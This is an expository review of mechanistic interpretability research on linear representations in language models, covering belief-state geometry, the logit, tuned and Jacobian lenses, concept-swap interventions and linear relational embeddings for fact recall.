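With artificial data, researchers can calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would believe and look for those beliefs in the model. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) did this using hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

In one of their examples, a process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point initially assigns probability 1/3 to each position in the cycle. If the first token is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the next token is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

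The general rule for updating a row of probabilities η after a token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. Apart from the division, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, each token multiplies the state by its own matrix, as in an input-switched affine network.

Beliefs contain more than predictions of the next token. In the example, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal probability both at the start and after seeing "10". But if the next token is 0, an observer who had seen "10" is certain that a 1 will follow, while one who had just started gives that 1 a probability of 2/3.

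Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. They fitted an affine map from the 64 entries of the transformer's final hidden state to the three probabilities. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, even when the fit used only 20% of the inputs and the test used the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, so it wasn't a product of the architecture.

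In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token probabilities, so an accurate model needs this information in its final hidden state in some form. The experiment's main contribution is to show that an affine map can extract it. The experiment also used a second process to look for information beyond the next token. This process emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The final hidden state did not keep all 36 distinct, but an affine map from the hidden states of all layers together did. Distances between the mapped states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

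This second result is good evidence that the model encodes more than the next token, but weaker evidence about geometry. An affine map with so many inputs may be able to put 36 clusters of points almost anywhere. The fractal has far more points, so it is a stricter test of shape.

Ordinary text presumably depends on many hidden processes at once. Representing a probability for every combination of states of ten independent processes with three states each would require 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers. A factored belief state, which has a separate belief for each process, would require only 20 and would lose no information as long as the processes stayed independent given the text. A language model could store beliefs about many processes linearly only if it used a compact representation like this.

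### Concept hierarchies

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tests relations such as "Osaka is part of Japan" and "Babe Ruth is a baseball player" in the middle layers of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It covers five domains, including names that span several tokens. For each domain and level of the hierarchy, the study fits an affine map from the hidden state of the lower concept (Osaka) to that of the higher one (Japan) at a later layer. The map's matrix is the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the later state with respect to the earlier one, averaged over eight examples. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a vector for being part of Japan. The study then predicts where a place belongs by finding the vector with the largest dot product with the place's hidden state.

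The test data came from separate branches of each hierarchy. For locations, the training data covered Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test data covered Asia and Africa. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B alongside those of a standard linear classifier, which had the advantage of being trained on some of the test data. The last column gives the share of cases in which swapping one concept's vector for another's made the new answer more probable than the original one.

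| Domain | Accuracy, affine maps | Accuracy, standard classifier | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

For example, one intervention made the model describe Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but another failed to make it describe LeBron James as a tennis player. The scores may be somewhat inflated, because the study chose the layers and the rank of the maps to maximise them. It also kept only relations that the model already answered correctly. That is reasonable for studying how models represent what they know, but the accuracies don't apply to all relations.

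The maps worked best when restricted to subspaces of about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120. These subspaces overlapped less between domains than within them, but the vectors in them seemed to be arranged similarly, grouped first by branch and then by depth. A measure of the difference in shape was typically 0.3 to 2.5 between two hierarchies and about 4.3 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. Part of this gap may come from how the study processed the vectors, since it scaled the hierarchy vectors to length one but took the nouns' hidden states directly from the model.

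Maps trained on one domain often identified the higher concept in another domain fairly accurately, but interventions based on them succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Even within the organisms domain, accuracy for Qwen3 14B was 0.76 but the intervention success rate was 0.12. A probe can therefore identify a concept accurately along a direction that has little influence on the model's answer.

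## Can a linear map to the output reveal what an intermediate layer holds?

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought to look for. A lens avoids this restriction by mapping an intermediate hidden state to a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "spider" gets one of the highest scores, the state may contain the concept of a spider, even if the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But training fits the output matrix only to final hidden states, so a lens that reuses it may miss concepts that earlier layers store along other directions.

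### Three lenses

Let h be the hidden state after a given layer, W the output matrix and norm the model's final normalisation. The three best-known lenses differ only in what they do to h before the usual output step:

| Lens | Next-token probabilities it assigns to h |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W norm(h)) |
| Tuned lens | softmax(W norm(Ah + b)) |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(W norm(Jh)) |

The logit lens (2020) treats h as if it were the final state. This is reasonable in late layers, because by then the residual stream contains most of what the final state will. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

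The tuned lens has a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. Researchers train them so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final probabilities. The affine map can therefore correct for a change of coordinates between the layer and the output.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from a study that Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to the hidden state at position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final state at t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian describes these effects to first order, and J is its average:

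J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

J is the average Jacobian over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which resembled pretraining text. Earlier work had averaged Jacobians for single relations, such as that between a musician and an instrument. Computing J requires no training, but it takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the final state. If J is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

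The Jacobian for a single prompt depends on how the model uses a concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves the concept's general tendency to make the model output a particular word, immediately or later. The later positions matter because models often retrieve facts before using them. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball", which is unlikely as the next word but plausible a little later.

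### One question, three readings

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a two-hop question that has the answer "red" and requires the model to work out first that it concerns Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. These were the top tokens:

| Lens | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
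| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onward |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens gives the right answer at early layers but does not show the intermediate step, because it is trained to predict the final output using anything in the hidden state that correlates with that output.

An invented example shows how the J-lens can avoid this. Let x be the strength of "Mars" in a hidden state, equal to 1 in the 1% of texts that involve Mars and 0 in the rest. Suppose the later layers pass x on unchanged as the score for "Mars". They also compute a score for "red", which is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 10(x − 0.5) otherwise. In texts about Mars, the final scores are 1 for "Mars" and 5 for "red".

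An affine map fitted to these final scores reproduces them exactly, so its top token is "red". The derivative of the "Mars" score is 1 in every text. The derivative of the "red" score is 10 in the 1% of texts about Mars and 0 in all others, so its average is 0.1. When x is 1, the averaged derivatives therefore give 1 for "Mars" and 0.1 for "red", which makes the intermediate step, "Mars", the top token.

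The example depends on the threshold. If the later layers computed the "red" score as 5x in every text, the average derivative would be 5, and the J-lens would skip "Mars" too. Nanda similarly explains that a tiny change to a state doesn't set off the non-linear steps that turn one concept into the next. It also follows that the J-lens should be bad at predicting the model's output, and through most of the network its next-token predictions were the worst of the three. The tuned lens's predictions were the best.

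Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more systematically on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop questions and word associations, but large for arithmetic, rhymes, spelling mistakes and prompts in several languages. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost none of the concepts for associations and rhymes. A J-lens built from only ten sequences beat the other two lenses.

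The tuned lens failed partly because, in roughly the first third of the network, its matrix A was close to the identity and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from b. Since b is the same for every input, the lens's predictions at those depths mostly reflected general patterns in text.

The J-lens did better than the logit lens on these tests, but most of the improvement came from including later positions. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The study presents J as a correction for the change of coordinates between layers, but these tests are weak evidence that mismatched coordinates were the logit lens's main problem.

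### The J-space

Each token's J-lens vector is its row in the matrix WJ. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the hidden state h. There are more tokens than dimensions, and the vectors usually span the whole space, so any hidden state can be written as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors in many different ways.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. This set is not a subspace. If the only J-lens vectors were three arrows for "French", "cheerful" and "formal", 120 degrees apart in a plane, the J-space for k = 1 would be three rays from the origin, although the arrows span the plane. The J-space component of a state is the nearest point in the J-space. In this example, a state 30 degrees from the nearest ray would have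 75% of its squared length in this component and 25% outside it.

From about layer 38 to layer 92, a median of about 25 J-lens vectors improved the approximation of real hidden states by more than random vectors did. Together they explained only a small part of the states' variance, never more than 10% beyond what an equal number of random vectors explained.

The share was also small for individual concepts. To get a vector for a concept without using the lens, the researchers took the hidden state just before the model's answer to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The median share of a vector's variance that lay in the J-space was 6 to 7%. These percentages depend on the choice of coordinates, and they don't measure how much the model relies on each part, which can only be tested with interventions.

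### Swapping one concept for another

In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Suppose it was about to say "Soccer". The researchers wrote the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" as the columns of a matrix V and computed

c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c are the weights with which the two vectors best approximate h, and σ exchanges them. The part of h at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After this swap at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

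A second test used two-hop questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-lens reading in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

In both tests, the researchers also compared the J-lens vectors with the two parts of a concept vector they had estimated without the lens. The first column of results shows the share of trials in which the new item reached the model's top five outputs. The second shows the share in which the answer implied by the new concept became the top output.

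| Vectors used for the swap | Naming an item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space weights held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The high success rate for naming is not very surprising. A J-lens vector is defined by its tendency to make the model say a word, so adding the vector for "Rugby" should make "Rugby" more likely. The contrast between 59% and 5% is more informative, because all the changes were the same size and the successful part accounted for so little of the original vector.

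The two-hop results are better evidence that the model computes with these directions, because the answer is not the word the researchers swapped in. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the swap worked because the vector for "spider" contained a bit of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

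The 28% in the table shows that the model can also use information outside the J-space. Most of this effect disappeared when the J-space weights were held fixed, so later layers probably used the outside information to write the new concept into the J-space. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports a related result for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When a concept was injected outside the J-space, the model denied the injection, but the injection still had causal effects.

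If the model uses a common direction for a concept, the same swap should work for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the J-lens reading, which happened most often with numbers.

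These experiments use the same vectors as probes and as steering vectors. The two are different mathematical objects, so the method isn't guaranteed to work. J-lens vectors worked better for swaps than vectors from the other two lenses in all three sizes of Claude tested. Deriving proper steering vectors might work better still.

The study also compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some theories of consciousness posit in the brain. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss the parallels and differences in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

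### What a reading can miss

A model can use information that never appears in a lens reading. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal width. When the model continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared among the top three J-lens tokens. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not change where it broke lines.

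Even a concept that appears in a J-lens reading may play no part in the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the top tokens whether the model had to continue the text or answer questions about it. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" led the model to answer "Victor Hugo" when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So a J-lens reading can omit some of what a layer holds and include concepts the model is not using at that moment.

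The vocabulary sets another limit, because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. When the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the best it could offer was "phot". The study's "template lens" can handle longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that the word would naturally complete, and the researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages. The vector for a word w is then

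(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant. This is a standard linear classifier for telling apart contexts that lead to the word from those that don't. It worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens got much worse as concepts became longer. But it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does, which is unsurprising for a method based on correlations.

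A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a spider with eight legs or eight spiders. Sums of concept vectors have the same problem, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same sum.

Averaging introduces its own bias. If strengthening a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero, and the J-lens misses the direction however much the model uses it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours what they call coherent features. These resemble the directions along which small disturbances to a system grow most, provided the growth is consistent. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat J as a first-order estimate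 of the model's expected future outputs and analyse its bias. They propose a modified lens that finds the correct intermediate concepts more often.

In the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain no concepts the model could name, or contain them in a form that the averaged matrix can't read. In an experiment that didn't use the lens, they took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", put a weighted average of two countries' embeddings where the country name would go, and gradually shifted the weights. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. The model's processing therefore changes at about the depth where the readings become meaningful, but the earlier states still carried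 information about both countries.

### Tests on other models

Anthropic asked Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the study. He was convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and thought the J-lens was a useful but noisy approximation of it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and give many false positives, so he recommends using its readings to suggest hypotheses, for instance in safety audits, but not to confirm them.

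Nanda and two colleagues also tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a J-lens computed from 25 prompts. The tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes worked, but those with rhymes and arithmetic did not, which may be due to errors in the replication or a weaker model. For two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. The intermediate swap may have an effect only because the vectors for concepts like "France" and "Paris" are related, so that changing one partly changes the other. They therefore did not clearly replicate the two-hop result from Claude, which is the strongest evidence that the lens finds real intermediate steps.

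One new finding from the Qwen experiments was that the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse without context. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for such phrases. English models may represent something similar, but the J-lens could not show it because their vocabularies have no single token for it.

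Other results on open models are mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a prompt that made a model write about a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. A second experiment injected concepts along their J-lens directions and asked the models what they were thinking of. Stronger injections of the concept of lightning eventually made Ouro-2.6B likely to report it. In Qwen3.6-27B, the concept also rose in the ranking but remained about a hundred times too low for the model to report.

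*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the J-lens and the logit lens on Minerva-7B, looking for information that the model had but did not express. In the later middle layers, four prompts gave a positive result with only the J-lens, and none did with only the logit lens. In early layers, the corresponding counts were six and four, which looks like noise. The difference in the later middle layers is in the expected direction, but the numbers are very small.

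An attempted replication on GPT-2 produced the most negative result. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 to compute J for the small model made little difference. But the J-lens is meant to find unspoken intermediate steps, so recovering the next token is not a fair test of it, and it did worst on this measure in Claude as well.

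The replication also measured how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five positions further on. The J-lens did worse here too, which is harder to explain away because J is meant to capture effects on later positions. A separate experiment on GPT-2 medium suggests that J gives too much weight to directions associated with grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J, which brings it closer to the logit lens, improved next-token predictions at every layer. None of these experiments looked for intermediate concepts, and GPT-2 may be too weak to compute many of them.

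## Can an affine map reproduce how a model recalls a fact?

To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model must recall that Davis played the trumpet. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual account of how this happens. Information about the subject builds up in the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. Attention carries information about the relation, here "plays the", to the end of the prompt, and further attention and feed-forward layers retrieve the answer. Much of this processing is non-linear, but for some kinds of fact a single affine map gives nearly the same answers.

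### One map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, call such a map a linear relational embedding, or LRE. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" after an early or middle layer, and let F(s) be the final state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Close to an example s₁, F(s) is approximately F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁), where J₁ is the Jacobian of F at s₁. Averaging over eight musicians gives a matrix and a fixed vector:

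W = average of Jᵢ, b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).

For a new musician, the LRE predicts the final state

F(s) ≈ βWs + b,

and the output matrix turns this into token scores as usual. The number β is a scaling factor.

If F were exactly affine, β would be 1. Hernandez and colleagues chose 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In the four relations for which they report measurements, moving from one subject to another changed the final state by 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. They suspect the cause is layer normalisation, which doesn't preserve scale. Any function that is flat near the subjects and steep between them would cause the same problem, because derivatives taken at the subjects would miss most of the change. So β corrects for some non-linearity, but it can help only if W already gets the direction of the change roughly right.

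### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the model's. The test covers only subjects for which the model gives the correct answer.

Causality measures whether the map can be used in reverse to change the answer. Suppose we want GPT-J to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Let o be the final state for Davis and o′ the final state for a guitarist, Cat Stevens. The edit adds

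Δs = W†(o′ − o)

to the hidden state at "Davis" and succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top token. W† is an approximate inverse that ignores the directions W almost flattens. An exact inverse would magnify those directions enormously, along with any noise in them. After this edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

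| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
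| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Average faithfulness was 0.59, and almost half of the relations scored above 0.6. Simpler methods did worse, including adding a fixed vector to s and fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples. GPT-J correctly output the names of about 200 people's fathers and dozens of CEOs, but the LREs reproduced very few of those answers.

Causality averaged 0.81 and was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, partly because it is an easier test. An edit only has to bring the hidden state close enough to a guitarist's for the later layers to produce the new answer, while a faithful map has to replace those layers. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the rank of W† for each relation to maximise causality. The causality scores are therefore good evidence that the maps find directions the model uses, but they don't show that the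 maps reproduce the whole process of recall.

The hidden state can contain a fact even when the model doesn't output it. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeated the error. On about 12,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time, while applying the relevant LRE to the hidden state at the subject's last mention gave it 54% of the time.

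### How far to trust the scores

Both scores check only the first token of the answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the faithfulness test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and showed that this can mislead. When the model was asked where people had studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match it without identifying any particular university. Two relations about the years presidents were born or elected at first had perfect scores because the first token was always a space. After a correction, they scored 0.74 and 0.79. The main contrast between relations also appeared in the new model, with faithfulness scores of 0.88 for capitals, 0.07 for fathers and 0.05 for CEOs.

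An affine map may still work when an LRE scores low, because averaging Jacobians is only one way to get a map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's answers to questions about a sentence from the hidden state for the sentence alone. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probes predicted answers about tense well, while LREs failed. LREs did about as well as the probes only on whether a statement was true. The two methods used different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

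This casts some doubt on Hernandez and colleagues' inference that recall of CEOs is non-linear. But the questions in the probe study had at most 20 possible answers. A trained map for CEOs would have to work on companies left out of its training data, and nobody seems to have shown that one can.

### When the matrix is enough

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, asked which part of the affine map does the work. They adapted the word pairs from BATS, the analogy test that earlier researchers had used on word vectors, and compared the full map with the matrix W alone. The figures are average faithfulness in GPT-J:

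| Relations | Matrix alone | Full affine map |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kinds of word form, such as plurals | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations, such as facts and word meanings | 40% | 61% |

Adding b to the hidden state without multiplying by W did not reproduce the word forms. Adding a fixed offset did work fairly well for inflections in word-vector arithmetic, but that offset connected two vectors of the same kind. Here, b would have to turn a state from an early or middle layer into a final state, and the two may use different coordinates.

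The difference between relations may depend on how much of the answer comes from the subject. A word's plural depends on nearly everything that identifies the word, so most of the answer comes from the subject. An object's colour is one of a few words, so a fixed vector that favours colours already narrows the choice a lot. Results from Llama-7b fit this explanation. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map scored 68%. For the colours of objects, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map scored 70%. The gap for plurals in these languages is larger than in English, where the two scores were nearly equal.

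Copying could also inflate the scores for word forms, since "cats" may begin with the same token as "cat". Xia and Kalita checked and found that the matrix usually ranked the correct full form above the bare stem. They did not test causality.

### Maps that several relations share

A map for one relation can also work for another, which we wouldn't expect if every relation had its own mechanism. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to every other relation's subjects and scored the results against the true answers instead of the model's. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65. Maps for relations whose answer is a country also worked on each other's subjects. Christ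 and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and not specific relations.

They also compressed the maps. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. A network with fewer than a million parameters, which builds each matrix from a vector for the relation, gave more correct answers than the original LREs, though it was trained on many more facts. On new subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer. It could produce maps for new relations only if they closely resembled ones in its training data, except in arithmetic, where it scored 0.96 on operations it had not seen after training on relations such as "plus 6".

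Rohweder and colleagues swapped parts of the maps for a country's capital and its largest city. They used 22 countries where the two differ, such as Australia. The capital map gave the right city for 12 of them, and it still got 12 right when its matrix was replaced with the one from the largest-city map. Putting the capital map's matrix into the largest-city map lowered that map's score from 12 to 8. The capital map's fixed vector gave no correct capitals by itself. So for these questions, the fixed vector mostly determines whether the map gives the capital or the largest city, and the matrix supplies information about the country. This can't be true of word forms, where the matrix alone is usually enough to get the right form.

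### Why one map could work

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a non-linear network could have a linear map for each relation. Suppose the vector for Miles Davis has several blocks, and the first encodes "trumpet" and the second "Illinois". A feed-forward layer has to keep the first block if the question is about an instrument and the second if it is about a birthplace. This choice is non-linear, because the relation controls what happens to the subject's vector. But once the relation is fixed, keeping one block and setting the others to zero is the same as multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix.

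Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts about N subjects and R relations this way, using vectors whose size grows only in proportion to R log N. They also trained small networks on artificial facts, froze the feed-forward layer and gave the subjects suitable new vectors. The networks then correctly answered questions about a new set of facts, so the frozen layer had learned to select answers, not just memorise them.

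If large models work similarly, LREs should do best when the subject's hidden state already contains the answer prominently. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by averaging Jacobians for the prompt "[subject] is known for", which doesn't mention the relation, and checking how highly the resulting readout ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Capitals ranked high and CEOs ranked low, and across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated with LRE faithfulness at 0.74.

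The correlation was weaker in six other models, at 0.43 to 0.69. In one of them, Qwen3 8B, adding a line break before the prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66, and the ordinary logit lens gave a still higher correlation of 0.79. Prominence in the hidden state therefore seems to explain part of the variation, but other factors matter, such as how often subjects and answers occur together in the training data.

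### An exact map for a single input

An LRE approximates one kind of recall. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) makes a claim that sounds much stronger, that a linear map can reproduce a language model's whole computation almost exactly.

The method relies on gates. Many current models use the function x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate on x. When x is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze the gate at 0.88, the function becomes multiplication by 0.88, which is linear and gives the right output for 2. The table compares this with the tangent, the straight line that touches the true curve at 2:

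| x | True output | Gate frozen at 0.88 | Tangent at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 | −2.60 |

Golden does the same to an entire transformer. The method freezes the gates, the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at the values they have for a given prompt. Only matrix multiplications and additions remain, so the final state is exactly a sum of the input embeddings, each multiplied by its own matrix. Together these matrices form the "detached Jacobian". *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of this work, reports relative errors below 10⁻¹³ for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models.

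This precision confirms that the method froze the right quantities, but it is not evidence that the model is close to linear. For any function f and any non-zero input x, the matrix f(x)xᵀ/(x · x) turns x into f(x). For example, multiplying by 3 squares the number 3, but it doesn't square any other number except zero.

Golden also reports that multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output. That comparison leaves out the constant term, which an LRE includes as b. With it, the ordinary Jacobian also gives the exact output at the chosen input. It is usually more accurate than the frozen version very close to that input, as it is at 1 and 3 in the table.

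"Locally linear" normally means that one map works throughout a small region. This is true of a simple ReLU network, whose matrix stays the same until the input to some ReLU changes sign. The detached Jacobian has to be recomputed for every prompt, so the later version calls the model "pointwise" linear and warns that the matrices can be extremely different for nearby inputs.

An LRE for capitals can be tested on countries that weren't used to compute it, and its predictions could all be wrong. A detached Jacobian offers no such test because its matrices are recomputed for each prompt. If the matrices from one prompt also worked for many others, that would be evidence of a common linear mechanism.

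Golden tried something like this in a small pilot, applying matrices computed from "The Golden Gate" to other prompts and mixing the results into a later layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". But these matrices have very low rank, so their outputs lie almost entirely along the same few directions for any input. Adding a fixed vector for the bridge may therefore have much the same effect.

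## Why would training produce linear representations?

A single affine map reproduces much of how GPT-J recalls capital cities but very little of how it recalls CEOs. A good explanation of linear representations should also explain why some concepts lack them. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training objective, in the statistics of text and in what later layers need. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

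### Matching odds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) analyses a simplified kind of text in which every token is a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A context settles some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the settled ones. The model gives each context and each token its own adjustable vector, without a transformer, and a softmax turns their dot products into next-token probabilities.

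Suppose the odds of female to male are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Let a be the logarithm of these odds, and let δ₁ = w_queen − w_king and δ₂ = w_woman − w_man be the differences between token rows. If the model has learned the right odds, the vector h of every such context satisfies

δ₁ · h = a = δ₂ · h.

It follows that (δ₁ − δ₂) · h = 0 for each of these context vectors h, so δ₁ and δ₂ have the same projection onto the subspace that the context vectors span. Their components orthogonal to that subspace may differ.

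The assumption is strong. It applies even to "woman" and "man" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where both words are impossible and their true odds are zero divided by zero. If the two genders are equally likely, *a* is zero and both differences vanish within the subspace, so the theorem doesn't determine their direction. Real concepts also depend on each other. For a concept that depends directly on *n* others, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, or 32 when *n* is 5.

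### A hidden classification problem

The argument from odds leaves out contexts that settle the gender, such as "She became the". In the simplified text, "king" has probability zero there. Let h_f be the vector of a context that settles only that the next word is female, and h_m the vector of one that settles only that it is male. For each pair of words with difference δ, Jiang and colleagues isolate the part of the loss that pushes the impossible words towards zero:

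exp(−δ · h_f) + exp(δ · h_m).

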